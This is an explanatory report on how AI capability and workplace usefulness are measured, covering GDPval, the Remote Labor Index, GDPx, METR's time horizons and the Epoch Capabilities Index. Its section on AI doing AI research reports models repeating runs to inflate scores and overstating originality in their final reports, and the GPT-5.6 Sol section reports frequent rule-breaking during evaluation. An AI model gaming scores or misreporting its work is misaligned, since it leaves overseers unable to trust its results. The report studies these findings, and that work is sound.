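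The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 48%. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. These results show that AI is good at producing the documents professionals chose, but those documents may not represent their jobs. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* points out that a summer camp director might consider managing activities and renting equipment typical recreation work, while someone at a city community centre might spend far more time on schedules and paperwork.

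*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on projects that freelancers have already been paid to complete. The researchers collected 550 projects from freelancers, most of them through the online marketplace Upwork, and kept 240. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, audio production and data analysis. Each has a written brief, the necessary files, and the freelancer's finished product. The projects took freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633.

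Mazeika and colleagues first tried grading with detailed rubrics, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. Their graders therefore compare the AI's whole product with the freelancer's. The AI succeeds if its product satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's does and a reasonable client would accept it. Three people grade each product, and the majority decides.

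When the test launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists the reasons for failure, and a piece of work could fail for more than one. About 46% of the failures involved poor quality, such as childlike drawings, and 36% involved incomplete work, such as a video that stopped early. Other problems included corrupt files and a house whose design changed from one picture to the next.

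Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable, which would probably do better. Not all of the rise came from better models, however, because the testers also improved the conditions:

- They raised the spending limit from $30 per project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5, whose use costs more.
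- They gave the agents up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional programs.
- They added a separate AI critic, which reviewed each product and sent it back for changes. Agents tended to be too optimistic about their own work.

Even with these advantages, Fable 5 might not have been cheaper than the freelancers. Most attempts failed, so if every attempt had cost the full $150, each acceptable product would have cost about $950. The actual figure is lower because many attempts cost less than the limit, but neither figure includes the cost of paying someone to find the acceptable products.

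GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers 11 specialist fields where its makers think the best models are worth the most money, including chip design, law, finance and biology. Its 206 tasks come from 14 companies that supply specialist data. Kan and colleagues report that when GDPx was released on 1 November 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 16.4%.

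| Test | Work | How a product succeeds | Best score at launch | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's staff tasks | 11 tasks in research, design and data | It meets the items on a list of employee standards (partial credit) | 65%, October 2026 | 82%, Fable 5.2, November 2026 |
| GDPval | Documents and similar products from 44 occupations | It wins or ties a blind comparison with an expert's work | 48%, September 2025 | 83%, GPT-5.4, March 2026 |
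| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | It is at least as good as the freelancer's, and a client would accept it | 2.5%, October 2025 | 15.8%, Fable 5, 2026 |
| GDPx | 206 tasks in 11 specialist fields | It meets the task's criteria, with no partial credit in law and finance | 12%, November 2026 | 19.3%, GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |

### Why the scores disagree

GPT-5.2 beat or tied with professionals in 71% of GDPval comparisons, but succeeded on only 2.5% of projects in the Remote Labor Index. Differences in the kind of work probably explain most of this gap. Language models are strongest at writing, research and programming, and much of GDPval consists of written documents. The Remote Labor Index was designed to include more of the design, video and audio work that people buy online, which requires an agent to use specialised programs and judge how the result looks or sounds.

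The length of the freelance projects seems to matter less. The Center for AI Safety found that models succeeded no less often on projects that had taken the freelancer longer. The models still could not do some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

Graders in GDPval do not know which product came from AI, but those in the Remote Labor Index do, because they use the freelancer's work as the reference. Any prejudice against AI would therefore lower its score in the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed more than 94% of the time, but this is weak evidence that the grading is reliable. When only 2.5% of products are acceptable, two graders who each accepted that share at random would agree about 95% of the time. However, some failures, such as an empty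 file or half a video, can be recognized without expertise.

Low scores on GDPx partly reflect how the test was designed. Kan and colleagues see its difficulty as an advantage because they wanted a test that would still distinguish between future models. In law and finance, work that misses one requirement scores the same as a blank page. Some models also have safety filters that make them refuse certain tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their developers intend. A refusal lowers the score even if the model could have done the work, so the score fairly reflects what a customer would get but can understate the model's ability.

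Even the ranking of the best models depends on the test. Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 points on Epoch's tasks and lost to it by about 3 on GDPx. An employer choosing between them would learn more from trying both on a few of its own jobs than from either result. None of these scores gives the share of all jobs that AI could do, since none of the tests uses a representative sample. The Remote Labor Index, for instance, leaves out work that requires talking to the client, and GDPx leaves out industries such as government and property.

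### Tests of AI doing AI research

AI companies particularly want to know whether AI can do AI research, because systems that improved their own successors could speed up everything else. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether a model could invent a training method as good as one people had recently published. The published method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), teaches a language model to learn from its own earlier mistakes.

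Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 hours each on the specialised chips used for AI training. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. They had to think of ideas, write the code, run experiments and decide what to try next. Epoch then compared their improvement with SDPO's.

GPT-5.6 Sol's method appeared to achieve 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. With equal training time, it achieved only 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

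Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeatedly ran nearly identical training runs, which lets luck improve the best score. If a useless method scores 50 on average and chance typically moves each run 2 points up or down, the best of ten runs will score about 53 without any real improvement. The models' working notes show that they knew this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model it was training. Its final report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both reports also described the methods as more original than they were.

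Two newer models had an easier task, because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by rebuilding part of SDPO, without citing a source for the idea. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but stopped after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper's text. The models therefore had trouble implementing a good idea as well as finding one.

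The comparison was hard for the models because Epoch chose a method that had worked, and most ideas that human researchers try fail. A typical researcher with the same chips might also have failed to match SDPO. The misleading reports are a more practical problem, because someone has to check all of a model's research before using any of it. Owen and Bye add that progress has been very fast, and that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

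Kirgis and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two research questions from studies that had not yet been published, so the models could not have learned the answers from their training data. The agents did all the engineering themselves. The researchers who had done the original studies rejected both of the agents' results.

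The two studies cover only one training method and two research questions, too few to show how often AI research would succeed. But both fit the results of Epoch's staff tasks, where models were better at programming than at deciding which experiment to run or what its results meant. They also fit Anthropic's report that Claude writes most of the company's code, since people still choose the projects and review the work.

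### Why high benchmark scores and weaker job performance coexist

Automatic grading is one reason a model can do well on benchmarks and poorly at a job. A programming benchmark usually runs a set of tests on the AI's code and counts it as correct if they all pass. In 2025, METR compared this method with human judgement by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from large open-source projects. The code passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was ready to merge into the projects' shared code. Common problems were missing documentation, too few new tests and code that would be hard for others to maintain.

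That model is now old, but METR found the same problem in a larger study in March 2026. It asked maintainers of open-source projects to review code that more recent agents had written and that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of it, even after METR adjusted for the fact that they also reject some good code written by people. The agents had no chance to respond to the reviewers' comments, as a human programmer would, and some of the rejected code might have needed only another hour's work. The study therefore shows that code that passes the tests is often unfinished, but it doesn't show that the agents are unable to finish it.

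A language model can grade work that simple tests cannot, but it makes mistakes of its own. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index that opened each product and decided whether a client would accept it. The researchers adjusted the judge until it accepted about 3% of older models' work, as human graders had. They then tried it on two newer models:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
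|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the AI models in roughly the right order, so it could be useful for comparing them. But it accepted more than twice as many products as people did. One reason is that a judge has to operate the same professional software that gives AI workers trouble. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied a convincing image-generated picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge would discover this only by opening the 3D model and looking at it.

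People are imperfect graders too. In OpenAI's study of GDPval, two experts judging the same comparison agreed only 71% of the time, and an automatic grader agreed with experts nearly as often, 66% of the time. But experts' disagreements may partly cancel out over many tasks, while an automatic grader that is too lenient will inflate every score.

Training widens the gap. A developer can have a model attempt a task thousands of times and reinforce whatever scores well, but only if grading is quick and cheap. Models therefore improve fastest at tasks that computers can grade, which benchmark designers also prefer. This happens even if nobody trains a model on the benchmark itself. Epoch AI adds that financial incentives also favor these tasks, because the United States has about 1.7 million software engineers, with a median salary of $133,000, and only about 350,000 people in writing jobs,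 who earn roughly half as much.

Benchmarks also tend to remove the context that makes a job difficult. Their designers write a clear question and supply only the relevant files, so that every model faces the same problem and the answer is easy to mark. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a test from the company Artificial Analysis that includes this context. Models work on projects that would last several weeks, using thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 did best, but it met every requirement on only 3% of the 91 tasks and cost more than $31 per task.

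In AA-Briefcase, weaker models overlooked important files or produced unusable work, which a manager would notice at once. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources. A reviewer may have to read those sources too to catch such a mistake, so a better model's work can contain fewer errors and still take longer to check.

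## Measuring speed by the length of tasks AI can complete

Percentage scores are a poor measure of progress over many years because they cannot rise above 100%, so every benchmark eventually saturates. METR, the non-profit that ran the trials of programmers, instead measures how long a task would take a person and whether an AI can complete it. Task length has no upper limit, so one chart can show every leading model since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019.

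On that chart, the length of the software tasks that the best models complete about half the time doubled roughly every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Since 2023 it has doubled about every four months. The chart is some of the best-known evidence on AI progress, and people often draw conclusions from it that the data don't support.

### How the method works

METR's researchers introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The January 2026 version has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

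1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people need one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. Where it has no reliable time, it uses an expert's estimate.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six to eight times, and each attempt passes or fails.
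3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. The length at which it crosses 80% is the 80% time horizon.
5. METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates on a scale where steady doubling makes a straight line.

The curve is logistic, which means that it slopes down from nearly 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

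chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. METR chooses the h and β that make the model's actual passes and failures most likely. Rearranging the formula gives the task length for any success rate p:

length = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

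A 12-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the AI works. AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR wants tasks that nobody can easily split up, such as fixing a complex program in which each repair exposes another fault. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems would not count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could share the work.

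### A worked example

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR put its 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, and its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes. These two numbers are enough to recover the whole curve. For a success rate of 80%, 1/p − 1 is one quarter, so 70 minutes must equal 719 minutes × (1/4)^(1/β). That makes β about 0.6, and the formula then gives a prediction for any length:

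| Time a person needs | Predicted success of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 10 minutes | 93% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 33% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 17% |

The predictions for a week and a month are extrapolations, since METR had no task longer than 30 hours.

This curve is much flatter than compounding errors alone would produce. If an agent made fatal errors at a constant rate and completed half of all 12-hour tasks, it would complete 80% of 3.9-hour tasks and 10% of 40-hour tasks. On this curve, the success rate is 80% at 70 minutes and 33% at 40 hours. The difference probably arises because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks lasting between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third,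 always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A second attempt would therefore not have helped with much of this work, and someone who knew which tasks the model could do would have found it far more dependable than a 50% success rate suggests.

### Success rates of 50%, 80% and 99%

METR uses a 50% success rate partly because it can measure that point with the fewest tasks. Critics often object that nobody would employ a worker who fails half the time, but whether such an agent is useful depends on the cost of checking its work. Suppose a person charges $720 for a 12-hour task and always gets it right, while an agent's attempt costs $50 and checking it costs $60. If the check catches every failure and the person redoes those tasks, the average cost per task is $470. If the check misses half the failures, using the agent is cheaper than hiring the person only when a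 missed failure does less than $1,720 of damage.

The objection is stronger for work that is hard to check, where the 80% horizon is more relevant. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is only a tenth as long as the 50% horizon. If both doubled every 131 days, the 80% horizon would reach 12 hours about 15 months after the 50% horizon did.

The 80% horizon is also less reliable than it looks. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so the 50% and 80% horizons are not independent measurements. METR (2026) notes that a model that improves on the very long tasks it usually fails can get a lower 80% horizon, because the whole curve becomes flatter. METR also recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon rose to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper.

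For 99% success, the formula gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 20 seconds, but this figure was not measured. Assuming a constant error rate instead, with the same 12-hour horizon at 50% success, gives about ten minutes, and METR's data cannot show which estimate is closer. A model that randomly failed one in fifty trivial tasks would have no 99% horizon.

METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and reliable human times for such short tasks are hard to get. A few broken tasks could also determine the result, since no AI can succeed on 99% of a suite in which 2% of tasks are impossible. METR expects the true 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the others, but this is an assumption.

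An employer who needs 99% reliability therefore has to test the agent on the job itself. To be 95% confident that the agent succeeds at least 99% of the time, the employer would need about 300 representative attempts with no failures. METR's entire suite, which includes tasks as short as one second, has fewer than 300 tasks.

### Two speeds

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives a doubling time of 196 days for the trend since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. Small differences in doubling time greatly change the projected dates for month-long tasks. The dates below start from Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and assume each rate stays constant.

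| Doubling time | Growth per year | 50% success on a month's work | 80% success on a month's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 3.6-fold | February 2028 | December 2029 |
| 131 days | 6.9-fold | June 2027 | August 2028 |
| 89 days | 17-fold | January 2027 | November 2027 |

Projections based on the seven-month and four-month rates differ by eight months at 50% success and by well over a year at 80%. Which rate to use depends on whether progress has really sped up and whether the faster pace can last.

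Some of the apparent acceleration came from a change in the test tasks. In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and corrected others. The estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Because the estimates for old models fell and those for new ones rose, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR considers the new set better, but there is no fixed rule for which tasks to include.

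The same proportional increase in task length also doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the data with a more flexible curve and found that tasks lasting from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, at an hour, which may have exaggerated the speed-up after 2023. It cannot explain the growth over the following year, when the longest horizon rose from one hour to about twelve, doubling roughly every 97 days on the harder part of the scale.

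*METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on the January figures, links the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which developers have a model attempt problems and reward its successes. Companies could quickly multiply the computing used for this training while it was a small part of their computing budget. The post predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending.

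### How the tasks ran out

A test can measure a model's horizon well only if it includes many tasks the model fails. By early 2026, METR had few such tasks left. Of its 228 tasks, 31 were at least eight hours long, and METR had timed people on only five of those and relied on estimates for the other 26.

The uncertainty grew accordingly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the central estimate of 12 hours literally. A handful of tasks can change it substantially. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks at which Opus 4.6 was unusually good. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks.

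Having so few tasks also makes it easier for companies to target the test. *how to game the metr plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks, and that the tasks' topics were public. A company could raise its score by training on similar problems, perhaps without intending to. A commenter replied that the case for exponential growth rests on six years of models and on similar trends in other data. This is a fair defence of the long-term trend, but any single model's score remains in doubt.

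The human times are another source of error. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. METR is more likely to have overestimated the length of the tasks that look longest. One rough correction for this cuts the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and slightly raises its 80% horizon.

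Such errors affect the growth rate much less. If every task took half as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with different treatments of the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although systematic errors could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave the harder tasks to more able people, the human times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks, which could change the doubling time.

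In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

### The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation

METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed how little the existing tasks could still measure. The model broke the rules of the test more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. METR worked out the 50% horizon in three ways, depending on how it scored those attempts:

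| Treatment of rule-breaking attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Leaving out the attempts has such an extreme effect because it removes all the data for several of the long tasks, and those tasks determine where a strong model's curve crosses 50%.

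Counting the attempts as successes makes little sense, because the model had not done the task METR set. Counting them as failures shows a customer how often the model completes work within the rules, but it may understate the model's ability, because the model might have succeeded honestly if it had tried. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

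### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published a new version of the chart, with longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing reporting by *The Information*, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. One of these models was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

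This fits the faster trend well. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, doubling every 131 days would give about 37 hours in September, and doubling every 196 days would give about 25. In January, Cotra expected the longest horizon to be 24 hours at the end of 2026 and gave a one-in-five chance that it would be above about 40. The comparison is rough because METR had changed the tasks again and the lengths of the new long tasks are estimates. But the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted for 2026 or 2027 had not appeared by November.

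The update also included tasks that depend on judgement, and the models did worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review* about two of these tests. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who often criticises claims about AI, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

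### Whether the trend is an S-curve

Growth that looks exponential at first often turns out to be the lower half of an S-curve, which steepens until an inflection point and then levels off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits such a curve to METR's data and puts the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

Results from later models have ruled out that particular curve. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The best models released around June 2025 had horizons of about 100 minutes, so the ceiling would be a little over three hours. Even the lower bound of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is well above that ceiling.

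The early inflection point came partly from how Ge and colleagues measured error. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so predicting double the true horizon counts as the same error whether the true horizon is 5 minutes or 3 hours. Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve by minimising squared errors in minutes, so a 100% error on a 5-minute horizon adds 25 to the total, while a 10% error on a 173-minute horizon adds about 300. The early models therefore have almost no effect on the fitted curve, even though the steady doubling of their horizons is the main evidence for exponential growth.

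Their other model is more interesting because it gives a reason for progress to slow. It represents capability as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and the later training in reasoning, each of which improves along its own S-curve. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of S-curves with staggered inflection points grows roughly exponentially as long as new curves keep arriving, and levels off after the last. Under this model, reasoning training kept the trend going when it was about to flatten, and continued growth needs another advance of similar size.

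With METR's data, this model puts the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026. It forecasts about the same progress as METR's seven-month doubling trend until early July, then a plateau. The newest AI system in the data had a horizon of 173 minutes in November 2025, and doubling every seven months would raise that to roughly six and a half hours by July. Opus 4.6 already had a horizon nearly twice that long in February. AI systems can now complete a week's work, which is very hard to reconcile with a plateau anywhere near the forecast level, although a later and higher one remains possible.

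METR rejects S-curves because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because tiny changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling when the data cover only the lower half of the curve. The second reason justifies distrusting any particular estimate, but it does not show that there is no ceiling. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to the January 2026 data and finds that they match the past about equally well but give very different forecasts. Ge and colleagues describe continued exponential growth as plausible and offer their model as an alternative rather than a rebuttal.

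### Tidy tasks and untidy work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions, everything needed to do them, and an automatic way to score the result. METR acknowledges that most paid work is much messier. In its original study, it found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and when it later reviewed code, it found that code that passes automatic tests is often not good enough to use.

The people in METR's tests are also new to each task, which puts them at a disadvantage compared with ordinary employees. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. A programmer who has worked on a project for years might need 20 minutes for something that takes a newcomer two hours, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may replace much less than two hours of that programmer's time.

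Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap with data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. Naam puts the 80% horizon of the best models on 1 September 2026 at 26.7 hours by METR's standard. That is 133 times the central estimate for real work at OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

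Much of this gap comes from how Naam arrived at 26.7 hours. Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons rather than using a METR measurement. If the 80% horizon had doubled every 131 days from Opus 4.6's 70 minutes, it would have reached about 3.5 hours by September. The gap with OpenAI's figure would then still be large, at about 17-fold.

Some real requests may also be impossible for anybody, an objection Naam discusses. If 10% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On Opus 4.6's curve, that alone would shorten the 80% horizon from 70 minutes to about 22.

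The most important disagreement is over whether the gap between METR's tasks and real work is stable. If the horizon for real work were always one-seventeenth as long as for METR's tasks, it would follow the same trend about 18 months late, and METR's doubling time would still be a good guide to progress. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If he is right, the horizon for real work has a longer doubling time than METR's. Four months of data from one company are too little to decide this, but the comparison will become more informative as companies publish more.

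### Comparing AI with people who also fail

Another criticism is that the method understates progress. METR holds AI to the same success rate at every task length, even though people also fail more often at long tasks. It also sets a task's length from successful human attempts. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that a better measure is the task length at which AI succeeds as often as people do. If AI's success rate falls more slowly with length than people's does, AI will eventually match people at every length, and this horizon will become infinite.

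The title's figure of about 840,000 years mainly shows how unstable the calculation is when two curves are nearly parallel. Using a stronger group of people for comparison moved the expected date of human-level performance on these software tasks from early to late 2026. The post's author does not think METR's records of human attempts are good enough for an accurate estimate. METR's tests were not built to measure how often people fail. Contractors who gave up on a task may have lacked a particular skill or seen little point in continuing, whereas a company would give the work to someone better suited to it.

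### Work other than software

To address the criticism that software is only one kind of work, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other benchmarks, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons at any given time. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so an AI that can do a day's work in one field may manage only minutes of work in another.

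Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that people use the chart as evidence that AI will soon replace much of the professional workforce, but that the chart's tasks cannot establish this. In a reply to readers, the writer adds that the other benchmarks do not provide independent support, because many of them also use guessed human times and unrealistic tasks, and AI companies train their models heavily for all of them. If the same flaws inflate every trend, agreement between the trends is weaker evidence than it appears.

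The method also assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI, which holds well for METR's software tasks. But the Center for AI Safety found no such pattern in the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index. In the formula, that makes β close to zero, so the curve is almost flat and may not cross 50% at any realistic task length. For design, music or animation, the number of hours a job takes a person may therefore be a poor predictor of whether an AI can do it.

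## Measuring speed by combined scores, new puzzles and unsolved problems

Time horizons mainly track progress in software. To keep measuring progress after a test becomes too easy, researchers also combine many benchmarks into one score, invent puzzles that no model can have seen, and try AI on unsolved problems.

A hard test may now stay difficult for AI for only months. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. The best model scored about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Fourteen months later, OpenAI reported a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

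Those two scores come from different versions of the test. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that Epoch AI's corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models much the same. But the corrections cannot explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems were faulty, and the best model of July 2025 had solved all of them without getting credit, its true score would have been only 47%.

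GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, is saturated too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that PhD-level experts scored 65% on it and the best model at the time scored 39%. The six models in OpenAI's September 2026 comparison scored between 92.6% and 96.0% on a subset called GPQA Diamond.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins tests

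The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts easy, old tests and hard, new ones on a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover fewer than one in five of the possible combinations, because nobody runs every model on every test. The statistics come from education, where examiners use them to compare students who took different exams.

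Each model has an ability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score changes on either side of that point.

An invented example shows how this connects models that have no test in common. Suppose an easy, a medium and a hard test all have a slope of 0.1. An old model scores 50% on the easy test and 10% on the medium one. By the formula, the medium test is 22 points more difficult than the easy one. A newer model scores 50% on the medium test and 10% on the hard one, so the hard test is 22 points more difficult than the medium one. If a third model takes only the hard test and scores 50%, its ability is 44 points above the old model's.

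Real scores are less tidy, so a computer estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together and allows for noise. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that this gives a range of plausible values for each model, and the published ECI is the average of that range. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because more extreme scores provide little information. The calculation does not use release dates, so the index's steady rise over time is a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

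The slopes also help explain why some tests saturate so fast. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty score of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
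| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

If the best models gain 14 points a year, they pass through the useful part of ARC-AGI in 11 months and the useful part of WeirdML in two and a half years.

The formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so the data don't determine where the scale starts or how large a point is. Epoch AI sets both by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025). A score of 174 therefore means that a model is ahead of GPT-5 by 1.2 times the gap between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It doesn't mean that the model is 16% better than GPT-5.

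### Fable 5.2 against the trend

Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Models without reasoning training improved by about 6 points a year.

GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November 2026, which is 459 days, or 1.26 years, later. The trend gives an expected top score of

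150 + 14 × 1.26 = 167.6

*The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which is 6.4 points above the trend line. The trend would have reached 174 about five and a half months later, in late April 2027.

Nearly all of this lead is recent. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162.5, less than a point above the same line. Chance seems unlikely to explain the whole jump, since the 90% interval for Fable 5 extends only about 3 points either way. Hong also names GPT-6.2 Astra, from a different company, as one of the top two models on the index.

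However, some of the lead may come from recalculation. Every new result changes the joint fit, so a model's score can change even when the model hasn't. Lee lists GPT-6 Astra at 166 points in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and by November the index had it at 169. If the newer fit also raised Fable 5.2 by 3 points, recalculation would account for almost half of its lead over the trend. Two months of data are also too few to establish a new speed after a long linear trend.

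The ECI and METR's time horizons agree on the earlier pace. Epoch AI notes that when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that ratio, 14 points a year is equivalent to a doubling every 130 days, almost exactly METR's figure for the period since 2023. The two measures agree partly because both rely heavily on programming.

### What a single number leaves out

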